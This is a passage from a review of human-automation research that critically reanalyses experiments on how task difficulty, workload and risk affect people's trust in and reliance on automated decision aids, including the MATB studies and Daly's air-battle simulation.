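In the first group, trust barely moved between 2 and 15 ships, while self-confidence fell by 0.88 points. Trust minus self-confidence therefore rose by 0.89 points, nearly all of it because people doubted themselves more. Use rose by 25 percentage points. With 2 ships the two ratings were almost equal and people were almost evenly split over whether to use the aid, as the subtraction rule predicts. In the second group, the gap was nearly the same at both levels and so was use. (The gaps that Patton reports for this group differ slightly from the differences between the mean ratings.)

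The ratings point to a direct effect on reliance as far as trust is concerned, with self-confidence as a likely route.

Trust minus self-confidence matches use less well for individuals than for averages. Across the whole experiment, it correlated with use at .32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. At the 2-ship level alone, the correlation was .05 in Patton's tables and .12 in the text. Only 41 people made choices at that level, so the true correlation could still be as high as .3.

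Trust was slightly higher at the hardest level, with 28 ships (3.49), than with 15 (3.34, p = .03). People may be more forgiving of a machine when they can see how hard the job is. But everyone in that group rated 28 ships before 15, so their trust may instead have declined over the session. The order was also fixed in the first group, where 2 ships always came before 15, but the passage of time is a less likely explanation for that group's drop in self-confidence of almost a full point.

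### How much harder the task became

Participants correctly identified the hostile ship and its behaviour on 74% of trials with 2 ships, 56% with 15 and 49% with 28. Patton put the chance of a correct guess at 25%, 3% and 1% and subtracted it from these scores, which left 50%, 52% and 48%. By that measure, the task was no harder with 15 ships than with 2.

Subtraction overcorrects, however, because people guess only when they do not know the answer. If they know it on a share k of trials and guess on the rest with success rate g, their accuracy is:

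accuracy = k + (1 − k) × g

Solving for k gives:

k = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

With 2 ships, k is (0.74 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 65%, compared with about 55% with 15 ships and 48% with 28. The task got harder at each step, though by less than the raw scores suggest. All of these scores include trials done with the aid, so they are only a rough measure of how hard the task was without it. Participants saw their raw scores on the screen, and Patton thinks they probably didn't correct them for guessing when deciding whether to use the aid.

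### Perceived difficulty

Patton designed the third experiment mainly to change how hard the task seemed without changing the task. The idea was that 15 ships would seem daunting to people who had just dealt with 2 and manageable to people who had just dealt with 28. This did not work, as the first group rated the difficulty of 15 ships at 3.97 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the second rated it at 4.15 (p = .36). In a pilot study with 30 people, the workload ratings had also leaned the opposite way from the prediction. The two groups' use of the aid with 15 ships did not differ significantly either, though Patton reports it as 70% and 83% in the tables and as 73% and 80% in the text (p = .20).

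The experiment therefore can't show whether perceived difficulty causes people to use automation. People who rated the task as harder were not more likely to use the aid (r = −.009), even though average rated difficulty followed much the same pattern as use, rising steeply from 2 to 15 ships (2.37 to 4.06) and only slightly from 15 to 28 (to 4.29).

Patton also ran logistic regressions, which estimate how the odds of using the aid change with one measure while the others stay the same. The first included perceived workload, perceived difficulty, self-confidence and trust. Higher self-confidence was associated with less use (coefficient −0.53, p < .001) and higher trust with more (0.39, p = .03), but neither perceived workload nor perceived difficulty predicted use. When Patton added task load, the number of ships, more ships predicted more use (0.06 per ship, p = .004) and higher self-confidence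 still predicted less (−0.45, p = .002), but trust no longer predicted use. Patton's abstract nevertheless lists perceived workload among the influences on use, which is based on the averages and not on these regressions.

Self-confidence and task load each remained significant in a model with only these two predictors. Some of the effect of difficulty may therefore be independent of self-confidence, at least as measured by a single question. For example, a person might turn the aid on because the screen looks crowded, without becoming less confident in their own ability.

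The task load coefficient of 0.06 is a poor estimate of the size of the effect, though. In the model, 13 extra ships roughly double the odds of using the aid, whether the number rises from 2 to 15 or from 15 to 28, but in the data nearly all of the change came between 2 and 15 ships.

A further model suggested that trust predicted use less strongly among people with high self-confidence (interaction −0.40, p < .01). Williams, Yuh and Jain found the opposite in their tracking task, where trust predicted use better among confident people. These results give little reason to expect self-confidence to moderate the effect of trust in the same way in every setting.

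*Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams* (2025) proposes that difficulty changes how readily people hand work to automation, based on the finding that people tend to think they are better than average at easy tasks and worse than average at hard ones. That finding is compatible with the evidence that people overestimate their scores most on hard tasks. A student who expects 60% on a hard exam and gets 45% has overestimated their score, but may still have believed that everyone else would do better. Choosing whether to use an aid also involves a comparison, so a person could overrate their own accuracy on a hard task and still decide that the machine is better at it.

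### Aids that are always present

An aid that is always present requires less foresight than one that people have to turn on, because its advice is already on the screen when they get stuck. To turn on a discretionary aid, people have to recognize that they need help, often before they have seen how badly the task will go. Patton suggests that people may have noticed the added difficulty in the experiments with always-present aids but not in the few early experiments on discretionary automation.

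Expectations alone can also change reliance. Schwark and colleagues (2010) told participants that some trials would be difficult, whether or not they were, and this made participants agree more often with an aid that was always present. The experimenters did not check whether participants saw those trials as harder.

Agreement is an especially poor measure of reliance when difficulty varies, because difficulty also changes how often the person and the aid agree by coincidence. Suppose an aid gives yes-or-no answers and is right 90% of the time, and a person ignores it completely. If the person is right 95% of the time, the two will agree on 86% of trials, provided their errors are unrelated. If a harder task lowers the person's accuracy to 60%, they will agree on 58%. Agreement falls by 28 percentage points even though reliance is zero in both cases, and a drop like this could hide a real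 rise in reliance.

In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) avoided this problem by letting participants revise their first answers after seeing advice. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph. The experimenters calculated the weight on advice, which is the size of the revision divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who first says 100, sees advice of 200 and changes to 150 has a weight of 0.5. The hard photographs showed large crowds, and each easy one was an enlarged quarter of a hard one.

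In the first experiment, with 530 people, the weight on advice was 0.15 higher for hard photographs than for easy ones. This included people who believed that the advice was the average guess of 5,000 other people, so part of the effect is that people rely more on any advice when they are struggling, whether or not it comes from automation. But difficulty had a slightly larger effect when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, by 0.036 in the first experiment, 0.038 in the second and 0.037 in the third. Each difference was statistically significant. In the second experiment, in which each person saw both labels, people favored the algorithm only on hard photographs.

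In the first experiment, adding controls, including people's confidence in their first estimate, reduced the effect of difficulty from 0.132 to 0.081. As in Patton's regressions, confidence and the other controls may account for part of the effect but not all of it. Bogert and colleagues did not ask participants how much they trusted the algorithm, so the experiments show that reliance changed but not whether trust did.

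Earlier experiments of this type produced different results. Bogert and colleagues cite Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who found that difficulty did not affect people's preference for algorithmic advice, and Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), who found that people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder. Bogert and colleagues argue that their own experiments varied difficulty more strongly and precisely than the earlier ones. The preference for algorithms may also depend on the task. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, human advice swayed people more than AI advice when the two were equally reliable.

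Relying more on advice for hard tasks helps only if the advice is good. In their third experiment, Bogert and colleagues made half of the recommendations twice the true number. People gave good advice about 0.11 more weight than bad advice, but difficulty reduced this difference by 0.146. On the hard photographs, people therefore seem to have followed bad advice about as readily as good advice, presumably because they couldn't tell 2,000 people from 4,000 and so couldn't spot the error.

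### Errors on easy tasks

People can spot an aid's errors most readily on tasks they find easy themselves. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested how such errors affect trust. Participants searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first study, the aid missed targets only on easy trials for one group and only on difficult trials for another. In the second, the aid made errors either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones. The errors on easy trials were misses for some participants and false alarms for others.

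In both studies, participants who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. Participants seem to have assumed that a machine that fails at something simple must be worse at something hard. That is usually true of people, but different things may be difficult for a machine. A program that misses a large target because of an odd shadow may still be better than any human at finding faint ones.

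This is a change in learned trust, but the situation also matters, because whether an error looks easy depends on the person watching. If two operators saw an aid make the same ten mistakes, the one who would have avoided them all would have more reason to lose trust in it.

### When the aid gets worse too

In Patton's second experiment, the automated aid became less accurate as the task became harder. By the end of a trial, it had outlined the hostile ship 89% of the time with 5 ships but only 62% with 20. Patton writes that the aid's accuracy did not change with difficulty in the third experiment, but that experiment used the same aid, so it was probably less accurate with 28 ships than with 2.

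The aid's drop in accuracy is unlikely to explain why people used it more, since a less accurate aid should attract less use. The drop may even have hidden part of the effect of difficulty. A more plausible alternative explanation is that the aid was more useful with 20 ships, despite being less accurate, because people's own accuracy had also fallen. The support for this depends on how the benefit is measured. The aid added about the same number of percentage points to people's accuracy in both conditions (18 with 5 ships and 19 with 20), but this raised their accuracy by half with 5 ships and more than doubled it with 20.

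Experiments that hold the aid's accuracy constant are a better test, and they show that difficulty can itself increase reliance. In the first two experiments by Bogert and colleagues, the advice was always correct, and people still gave it more weight on hard photographs. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and could consult an algorithm if they were unsure. The experimenters told them that it was right 70% of the time, whatever the difficulty. People tended to ignore it on easier tasks and rely on it on harder ones. This was sensible, because a person can do better than 70% on an easy display but not on a very hard one. Zhang and Yang, who varied difficulty and the aid's accuracy separately in a categorization task, found that the benefits of the aid were most evident when the task was difficult.

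A decline in the aid's accuracy would cast more doubt on the finding that trust stayed level. If the aid in Patton's third experiment did worse with 15 ships than with 2, its extra errors should have lowered trust. Trust may have held steady because people excused errors on a task they found hard themselves, which would fit the results of Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson. In that case, difficulty did affect trust, by offsetting the fall that the extra errors would have caused. Participants may also not have noticed the extra errors, since they never learned which ship was hostile.

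## Workload and how much people say they trust

People may need help with an easy task because something else is keeping them busy. A pilot who normally has no trouble watching the engine gauges may neglect them while flying by hand through turbulence. Researchers studying this usually make a concurrent task harder and leave the automated task unchanged, which keeps the aid's reliability constant.

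### Task load and workload

Task load is the demand that an experimenter or the environment imposes, whereas workload also depends on the person's resources. An experimenter can set the task load exactly, for instance by doubling the number of radio calls, but has to measure the resulting workload. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020) uses Hart and Staveland's definition of workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. By this definition, workload does not have to rise with task load, because people can let their performance slip instead of trying harder.

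In 1988, Hart and Staveland published the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), now a standard questionnaire for measuring workload. Despite its name, it does not measure task load. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. Researchers often add up the six ratings, which gives a total from 6 to 126 if each scale has 21 steps. Two people with the same total may have had quite different experiences, since one may have found the task tiring and the other annoying.

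### A simplified cockpit

Much of the research on workload and trust uses the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA program that puts up to four flight-related tasks on one screen. *Military experience predicts military multitasking better than laboratory measures in officer cadets* describes all four. In the tracking task, people use a joystick to hold a drifting circle near the centre of a target. In system monitoring, they watch gauges and press a key when a pointer strays too far. In the communication task, they retune a radio when a message addressed to them comes through. In resource management, they switch pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level.

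Researchers at Old Dominion University in Virginia have used the program for a series of experiments on trust. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) describe a typical set-up in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*. Participants do the tracking task by hand and have an automated aid for system monitoring, which shows a green light when the gauges are normal and a red one when a gauge has strayed. The aid is 70% reliable, giving 14 genuine warnings and six false alarms in a 20-minute block, and it never misses a fault. To raise the task load, the experimenters double the frequency of the force that pushes the circle off target, from one cycle about every 17 seconds to one about every 8.

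The trust questionnaire in these experiments comes from Chancey and colleagues (2017) and follows Lee and See's idea that trust has three bases. Performance-based trust depends on what the automation does, process-based trust on how it works, and purpose-based trust on why its designers built it. Participants rate 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 12. Five statements concern performance, five concern process, and three concern purpose, so the performance and process scores each run from 5 to 60.

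### Less looking and lower trust

Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) ran the first of these experiments on task load. The aid was 70% reliable throughout. When tracking was harder, participants rated its performance and process substantially lower, but not its purpose, and they looked less at the gauges.

Karpinsky and colleagues proposed that participants trusted the aid less because harder tracking left them less attention for the gauges. In this explanation, they looked at the gauges less often, so they learned less about whether the aid's warnings were right and formed a less accurate picture of the aid.

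The last step needs a further assumption, because a less accurate picture of the automation is not necessarily a less favourable one. Someone who checks ten of the 20 warnings at random will find, on average, that seven are genuine, which is the same 70% as among all 20.

Checking fewer warnings would lower trust if people began with a low opinion of the aid and needed good experiences to raise it. Suppose a participant expects half of the warnings to be genuine, and gives this expectation as much weight as ten checked warnings. After checking all 20 and finding 14 genuine, she would estimate the aid's reliability at (5 + 14) / 30, or 63%. After checking only ten and finding seven genuine, she would estimate it at (5 + 7) / 20, or 60%. But if she had expected 90% of the warnings to be genuine, her estimates would be 77% after 20 warnings and 80% after ten, so checking fewer would leave her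 with more trust.

Some evidence suggests that people's trust starts too low. In Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), *Automation to Autonomy*, 75 people used a 70% reliable aid, and their performance-based trust rose over three sessions. In the 2019 experiment, the experimenters told participants beforehand that the aid was imperfect but not how imperfect, which may have encouraged low expectations.

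Busy people may also overlook an aid's errors. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) describes an experiment in which 96 people supervised automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They were worse at noticing failures when workload was high. This supports the idea that busy people have a less accurate picture of the aid. However, people who overlook its failures should trust it more, not less.

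### Adding a risk

In the 2019 experiment, Sato and colleagues asked whether Karpinsky's participants had neglected the gauges because doing poorly had no consequences. They recruited 40 people and told half of them that poor performance would mean repeating the experiment, though nobody had to. They analysed data from 38 participants. The warning increased the perceived risk, which this group rated at 44.36 on a scale from 5 to 60, compared with 30.02 in the other group. Everyone did one block with easy tracking and one with hard tracking, and rated their trust halfway through each.

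| Performance-based trust (5–60) | Low task load | High task load | Difference | Bayes factor for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk group | 46.31 | 42.84 | −3.47 | 0.75 |
| High-risk group | 45.21 | 48.47 | +3.26 | 1.88 |

When tracking was harder, the low-risk group reported lower trust and the high-risk group reported higher trust. The Bayes factor for this interaction between tracking difficulty and risk was 4.60.

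A Bayes factor compares how well two statistical models predict the results:

Bayes factor = probability of the results if there is an effect / probability of the results if there is no effect

The Bayes factor of 4.60 means that the results were 4.6 times as probable under a model with the interaction as under one without it. A value of 1 would favour neither model, and values below 1 count against an effect. The Bayes factor for an overall effect of load on trust was 1/4.11, so the results were about four times as probable if load had no overall effect as if it had one. Unlike p-values, Bayes factors can provide evidence that there is no effect.

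To get the odds that an effect is real, one multiplies the Bayes factor by the odds one would have given before seeing the results. With a Bayes factor of 4.60, someone who had thought the interaction as likely as not would now consider it 82% likely (4.60 / 5.60), and someone who had given it one chance in five would now put it at 53%.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that trust increases under high workload when there is a risk. This claim concerns only the high-risk group, where the Bayes factor of 1.88 would raise a person's confidence in it from 50% to 65%. The same difference is significant by a conventional test (p ≈ .035), but that is also fairly weak evidence from 19 people. The low-risk group's result slightly favours no difference. The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that workload affected the two groups differently, but does not establish that trust rose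 in one group or fell in the other.

The title is also wrong about workload. Participants' NASA-TLX scores averaged 51.7 under high task load and 49.8 under low task load, and the Bayes factor of 1/3.31 favours no difference. Sato and colleagues suggest that the harder tracking mainly required more hand movements rather than more thought. Participants may also have let their performance slip instead of working harder. They made mistakes on 26% of genuine warnings under high load and 19% under low load, although the evidence for this difference was weak (Bayes factor 1.66).

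The time people spent looking at the gauges did not clearly differ between the load conditions either. That fits Karpinsky's explanation, since load had no overall effect on trust in this experiment. But the explanation can't account for a rise in trust under high risk. Busy people depend on the aid more when they have something to lose, and Sheridan thought dependence could raise trust, so dependence may have caused the rise, if it was real.

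### Putting one task first

Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, tested whether people trust the aid less when tracking is hard because they prioritize the tracking task. They recruited 40 students, analysed data from 34, and added the fuel task so that participants did three tasks at once. They reverse the 2019 result when they summarize it, stating that load lowered trust only under high risk.

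Each participant received a personal target for tracking accuracy, based on their average in practice. The target was one standard deviation better than that average for the "tracking priority" group and one standard deviation worse for the "equal priority" group. The easier target was in effect an instruction to ease off the tracking and attend to the other tasks.

This time participants reported a higher workload with hard tracking than with easy tracking, even though the tracking task was the same as in 2019. Their NASA-TLX scores averaged 77 and 66 respectively (Bayes factor 376). The third task had probably used up the spare capacity that let the 2019 participants handle harder tracking without much strain. With hard tracking, participants also spent less of their time looking at the gauges (11% compared with 13%). Performance-based trust averaged 41.62 under high load and 44.18 under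 low load, a drop of about half a point per statement on the 12-point scale. The evidence for this drop was modest (Bayes factor 3.24), but the evidence for a drop in process-based trust was strong (22.86).

Sato and colleagues had predicted that higher load would lower trust in the tracking priority group and have less effect in the equal priority group. They found the opposite for performance-based trust. As load rose, it fell from 45.53 to 40.41 in the equal priority group (Bayes factor 16.64) but stayed at 42.82 in the tracking priority group (Bayes factor 1/4.00, in favour of no change).

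They suggest that people who put tracking first had little attention left for the aid at either level of load, so harder tracking made no further difference. The eye-movement data do not fit this well. The tracking priority group looked at the gauges less overall than the equal priority group (10% of the time against 14%), so on Karpinsky's explanation it should have trusted the aid less. But average trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 42.82 and 42.97. There was also no clear sign that load reduced looking at the gauges more in one group than in the other.

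The result for priority may be a chance finding. The Bayes factor for the interaction was only 3.46, the groups had 17 people each, and the result went against the prediction. It also did not appear in process-based trust, which fell as load increased, with no clear difference between the groups.

Participants also filled in the Checklist for Trust, but the experimenters found no substantial evidence that load or priority affected those ratings. They attribute the discrepancy to the two questionnaires' different origins. Chancey and colleagues based theirs on Lee and See's theory, whereas Jian and colleagues developed the checklist by having people compare words related to trust and distrust.

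A more specific possible explanation is the wording of the statements. All 13 of Chancey's statements mention performing well, for example that the aid's advice reliably helps the person to do so. The checklist's statements mostly describe the system itself, for example as dependable or deceptive. A participant who was slower and made more mistakes under high load could fairly say that the aid had helped them less, while still thinking it just as dependable. Several of the process statements are also about whether the person understands the aid, and someone too busy to study it might give a lower rating without thinking any worse of it.

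### Interruptions

Frequent interruptions are another form of workload. Sato, Jackson and Yamani (2024), in *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking*, combined the tracking and monitoring tasks with radio messages. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the eye-movement data and describe the design in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*. Forty undergraduates each did one 20-minute block with easy tracking and one with hard tracking. One group received four messages per block and the other 16.

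Harder tracking again lowered trust in the aid and made people look at the gauges less. More frequent interruptions from messages did not change trust, but they slowed people's responses to the messages when tracking was easy.

Cui and colleagues found that harder tracking and more frequent messages changed people's scanning in opposite ways. They measured how widely people spread their gaze with a quantity called entropy:

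H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that a person is looking at display i, and the sum runs over the three displays. A person who divides their gaze equally among the displays has an entropy of 1.58, while one who spends 90% of the time on one display and 5% on each of the others has 0.57. Average entropy fell from 0.72 with easy tracking to 0.58 with hard tracking, as people concentrated on the tracking display. It rose when messages were more frequent. Cui and colleagues think frequent interruptions led people to scan all three tasks more broadly in anticipation of the next message. They doubt that the time spent answering the extra messages could explain the rise, although the 12 extra messages lasted 30 seconds each, for a total of six of the 20 minutes.

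If people lose trust because a task draws their eyes away from the aid, hard tracking should lower trust more than occasional messages do, and the experiment found that it did. However, the experiment was less likely to detect an effect of messages, because it tested them by comparing two groups of about 20 people, whereas each participant experienced both levels of tracking. It could therefore have missed a modest effect of interruptions on trust.

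### A single decision

Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, in *In Automation We Trust?* (2016), found a similar link between workload and trust in a very different task. In an online survey, 126 undergraduates chose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. An automated map showed where bombs had gone off and where insurgents were active, which implicitly favoured one route. A human intelligence officer recommended another in a 30-second video. Participants then rated their trust in each source, their workload and the risk they perceived.

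People who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. With perceived risk and general willingness to trust held constant, a one standard deviation increase in workload went with a quarter of a standard deviation decrease in trust (β = −.25, p = .005). Workload did not significantly predict trust in the officer, so it does not seem to have reduced trust in every source of advice.

Pearson and colleagues measured workload but did not manipulate it, so they can't show that it lowered trust. A participant who found the map confusing might have reported more workload and also trusted the map less, without either causing the other. The six workload ratings also agreed poorly with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was .49, and researchers usually want at least .70). Pearson and colleagues think this is because some questions, such as the one about physical demand, hardly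 apply to clicking through a survey. Inconsistent measurement usually weakens the observed correlation, so the true link may be stronger, but it also makes the meaning of the total score less clear.

Karpinsky's explanation does not apply to this task, because participants encountered each source only once and had no series of warnings to watch. Pearson and colleagues suggest that judging whether automation deserves trust takes effort, and that people with a lot to do may not think the effort worthwhile. Their participants had to work out the map's advice, whereas the officer stated his directly.

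### Why trust might fall

Harder tracking lowered trust in the 2018, 2022 and 2024 experiments but had no overall effect in the 2019 experiment. The same research group ran all of them, with similar aids and mostly with students who were new to the task, so they are not fully independent replications. Experienced pilots with a settled opinion of their warning system might not change that opinion after 20 busy minutes.

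Perceived workload alone does not explain the results. It fits Pearson's survey and the difference between 2019, when rated workload hardly changed and trust did not fall overall, and 2022, when both changed. But in 2022 performance-based trust fell in only one of the two priority groups, and there was no clear sign that workload rose more in one group than in the other.

The idea that people trust the aid less because they see less of it is also hard to reconcile with how participants had to respond to warnings. They had to correct the stray gauge after a genuine warning, but only reset the lights after a false alarm. To respond correctly, they normally had to look at the gauges, which showed whether the warning was right. In the 2022 experiment, they responded correctly to 91% of genuine warnings under high load and 94% under low load. Although they looked at the gauges for less time when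 they were busy, they still seem to have learned whether nearly all of these warnings were right.

*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people with higher performance-based trust looked at the aided task less. In the 2025 experiment, people also looked less as their trust grew over the three sessions. Researchers usually take frequent looks at the automation as a sign of distrust, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*.

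These findings do not rule out Karpinsky's explanation, because the influence could run in both directions. People who trust an aid may feel less need to check it, and people who are kept from checking it by another task may fail to build up trust. A correlation across people can't separate these two effects. But the findings do mean that researchers can't infer a loss of trust from a drop in looking, and the experiments have not shown that the drop caused the lower ratings.

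Two other explanations are at least as plausible, and neither requires busy people to believe that the aid is less reliable. The wording of the questionnaire suggests that they may rate the aid lower because it actually helped them less or because they understood it less. Or they may give it a cautious rating to avoid the effort of judging it.

An experiment could separate these explanations by telling participants through headphones, after each warning, whether it had been genuine. They would then know the aid's record without looking at the gauges. If trust still fell under high load, checking the gauges less often could not be the main reason. Asking participants to estimate what share of the warnings had been genuine would show whether load had changed their beliefs about the aid or only how helpful they found it.

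Busy people who report less trust in automation do not necessarily use it less. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators complied more with an aid's prompts when their workload was higher, and their trust ratings did not predict how much they used the aid.

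## Workload, attention and the use of automation

Workload can make people rely on automation more without making them trust it more. A busy person has less attention for each task and less time to check the automation, and may be unable to keep up without it. Workload would then affect reliance directly, or moderate the link between trust and reliance.

### Why busy people might rely more

Handing one task to automation frees attention for the others. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 young adults do three tasks from the NASA battery at once: tracking, watching gauges and managing fuel. For most of them, software took over one of the tasks for ten minutes at a time. People tracked more accurately while the software handled the gauges or the fuel, and spotted straying gauges faster while it handled one of the other tasks, though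 the gains shrank with practice. The experimenters also built small errors into the automated tasks, such as a slow drift of the tracking target. Participants later reported half of the errors in tracking, 40% in monitoring and a quarter in fuel management, so they were watching the automation, but not closely.

Checking the automation's output also takes time and attention. In Fields's 2001 military simulation, participants could contact a source to verify information they suspected an enemy had altered. According to Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, participants said they had been too busy to do so or had forgotten that they could.

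A simple calculation shows when checking is worthwhile. Suppose a person believes that an aid is right with probability p. An error that slips through costs L points, and the time spent on a check costs C points on other tasks. If a check always reveals an error, it is worth making when:

(1 − p) × L > C

Suppose that missing an error by the aid loses 20 points (L = 20). Someone who thinks the aid is right 90% of the time expects a check to save 2 points, while someone who thinks it is right 70% of the time expects a check to save 6. If the effort of checking is equivalent to losing 1 point, both should check. If a heavier workload raises that to 4 points, only the person with less trust in the aid should check, and at 8 points neither should. Each person's trust stays the same throughout, but at the highest workload it no longer affects what they do.

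Operators sometimes have too little time to do all their work by hand. Suppose an operator needs eight seconds to direct an aircraft manually and two seconds to accept a recommended course. Six aircraft a minute take 48 seconds by hand, so an operator who distrusts the recommendations can ignore them all. With 15 aircraft a minute, the operator can direct at most five by hand and must accept recommendations for the other ten. Directing more by hand would leave some aircraft without directions.

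Workload can also reduce reliance, when operators are too busy to set the automation up.

### An air battle with suspect software

Daly tested whether task load alters the link between trust in automation and use of it. Forty officers and cadets directed aircraft in a simulator for training weapons directors, who control fighters from a radar plane. None had done the job before. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three mouse clicks. The software also recommended moves, and participants could accept one with a click or all the current ones from a menu.

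Daly assigned participants to four groups of ten. Two groups read in their briefing that an enemy attack had shut the system down for a time and that its recommendations might now be unreliable. The other two read a similar briefing without this warning. The software was the same for everyone, because the computers were not powerful enough to alter its output during a session. Any difference in trust therefore came from the briefing rather than from errors participants had seen. In the high-load scenario, participants had to deal with about two and a half times as many friendly and enemy forces. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 6 on seven statements, once before the briefing and again after the scenario.

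| Condition | Trust after the scenario (1–6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Low load, no warning | 4.72 | 82% |
| High load, no warning | 4.90 | 84% |
| Low load, warning | 3.54 | 42% |
| High load, warning | 3.38 | 62% |

In the experiment that Biros, Daly and Gunsch published as a journal article in 2004, high load raised reliance mainly among people who had read the warning. They accepted 20 percentage points more of the recommendations under high load than under low load (p < .05), although their trust was if anything slightly lower. Among people who had not read the warning, the difference was only 2 points. Other researchers often cite the experiment more simply, as showing that load raises reliance.

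Daly concludes that load moderates the link between trust and use, and the averages fit this. Under low load, the warning lowered trust by 1.18 points and acceptance by about 40 percentage points, or 34 percentage points for each point of trust lost. Under high load, it lowered trust by 1.52 points but acceptance by only 22 percentage points, or about 15 for each point of trust lost.

However, Daly did not test whether the effect of load differed between the two briefings. The study compared the four groups in pairs, and finding a significant effect of load in one pair but not in another does not establish that the two effects differ. A direct test using the published means gives p ≈ .055, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the effects of about 0 to 37 percentage points. The evidence that load raised acceptance on average across both briefings is somewhat stronger (11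 points, p ≈ .02).

People who had not read the warning already accepted more than four-fifths of the recommendations under low load, so they had less room to increase. This explains only part of the difference, because a gap remains when acceptance is measured in odds, which allow for such a ceiling. High load multiplied the warned participants' odds of accepting a recommendation by about 2.2, compared with 1.1 for the others. The menu option may also have inflated acceptance under high load, because with more forces in play, more recommendations could be waiting at once, and a single click would accept them all.

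The warned participants seem to have relied more without trusting more, but groups of ten are too small to be sure that trust stayed level. The difference in trust between the two warned groups was −0.16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to +0.5. At the low-load rate of 34 percentage points of acceptance for each point of trust, a half-point rise in trust could account for most of the 20-point rise in acceptance. Participants gave the second rating after using the software, so using it may have affected their rating.

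Trust and acceptance had a correlation of .68 across all 40 participants. Much of this is probably because the warning lowered both. The correlation does not show that people with more trust accepted more recommendations than others who had read the same briefing.

### Following false alarms

Daly did not vary the quality of the recommendations, so the experiment cannot show whether busy people follow bad advice. McBride, Rogers and Fisk examined this in 2011 in two experiments, one with younger adults and one with older adults. Participants did two tasks at once at three levels of workload, with an aid that was 70% reliable.

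Younger adults complied with the aid more when workload was high, even when complying hurt their performance. They had particular trouble recognizing false alarms, which requires rechecking the evidence, and busy people have less time to do that. Older adults also performed worse as workload rose, but their use of the aid did not change. Like the participants in Daly's experiment who had not read the warning, they already followed the aid at a fairly high rate.

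The younger adults' results fit the idea that workload makes it harder to spare the time and effort to check the evidence. However, a rise in compliance does not by itself show that their trust stayed the same. Workload may also have worsened their judgement, as well as leaving them less time to use it, in which case some of the extra compliance would come from people who checked the evidence but misread it.

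### Army aviators

Ranes and colleagues studied 17 aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. The aviators did all four tasks of the NASA battery at once, in four trials of about five minutes each. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt also offered it when their performance on a task fell below a threshold. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

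The aviators rated their workload several times during each trial. Their ratings averaged 20.78 when they followed a prompt and 15.85 when they did not. This difference was significant in the main analysis (p < .001) and in a second analysis designed for outcomes that vary little (p = .036). The aviators also rated their trust after each trial, but these ratings did not predict whether they followed prompts (p = .39) or switched the automation on unprompted (p = .99).

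Unprompted use of automation depended on the task. Across their 68 trials, the aviators turned it on without a prompt 59 times for fuel management and 51 times for tracking, but only 25 times for the radio and 24 times for the gauges. Ranes and colleagues point out that fuel management and tracking need continuous attention, so automating them relieves the operator more. They report the link with workload only for prompted use. A prompt saves the operator from deciding when to seek help, which may matter most when the operator is already busy.

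Ranes and colleagues measured workload but did not assign it, so they cannot show that it caused the aviators to accept help. The prompts appeared when an aviator's performance was slipping, so an aviator who was doing badly might have felt busier and been readier to accept help, without feeling busier being the reason. Use of the automation did not differ between the experiment's two task-load conditions, but both conditions mixed easy and hard stretches and differed mainly in their order, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of load.

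For every additional 10% of the time that the aviators had the automation on, their task scores rose by about one point, but their workload ratings did not change (p = .96). Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation and so saved less effort than one might expect. They recorded eye movements, which could help test this, but have not yet analysed them.

The lack of a link between trust and use is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because there were just 17 aviators. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a larger study of people who received advice from an automated system, trust and compliance correlated at .45. An experiment with 17 people, with one trust score and one compliance score each, would miss a correlation of that size more than half the time. The four trials from each aviator help, but not as much as four times as many aviators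 would.

The experiment also found no difference in use between 70% and 90% reliable automation. Ranes and colleagues think the aviators may have considered both good enough. But reliability has affected use in many other experiments, so this one may instead have been too insensitive to detect its effect. The results are therefore compatible with workload affecting compliance directly, and with trust having a moderate effect that the experiment did not detect.

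### Missed failures

Relying on automation becomes dangerous if people stop noticing when it fails. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on this problem, with 40 people in total. In the main set-up, participants did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while automation handled the gauges.

The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, which involved 24 adults. When a gauge's pointer strayed, the automation normally lit a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. If the automation missed the fault, a green light stayed on, and the participant had to notice that the pointer had strayed and press a key. A fault that neither the automation nor the participant caught disappeared after ten seconds.

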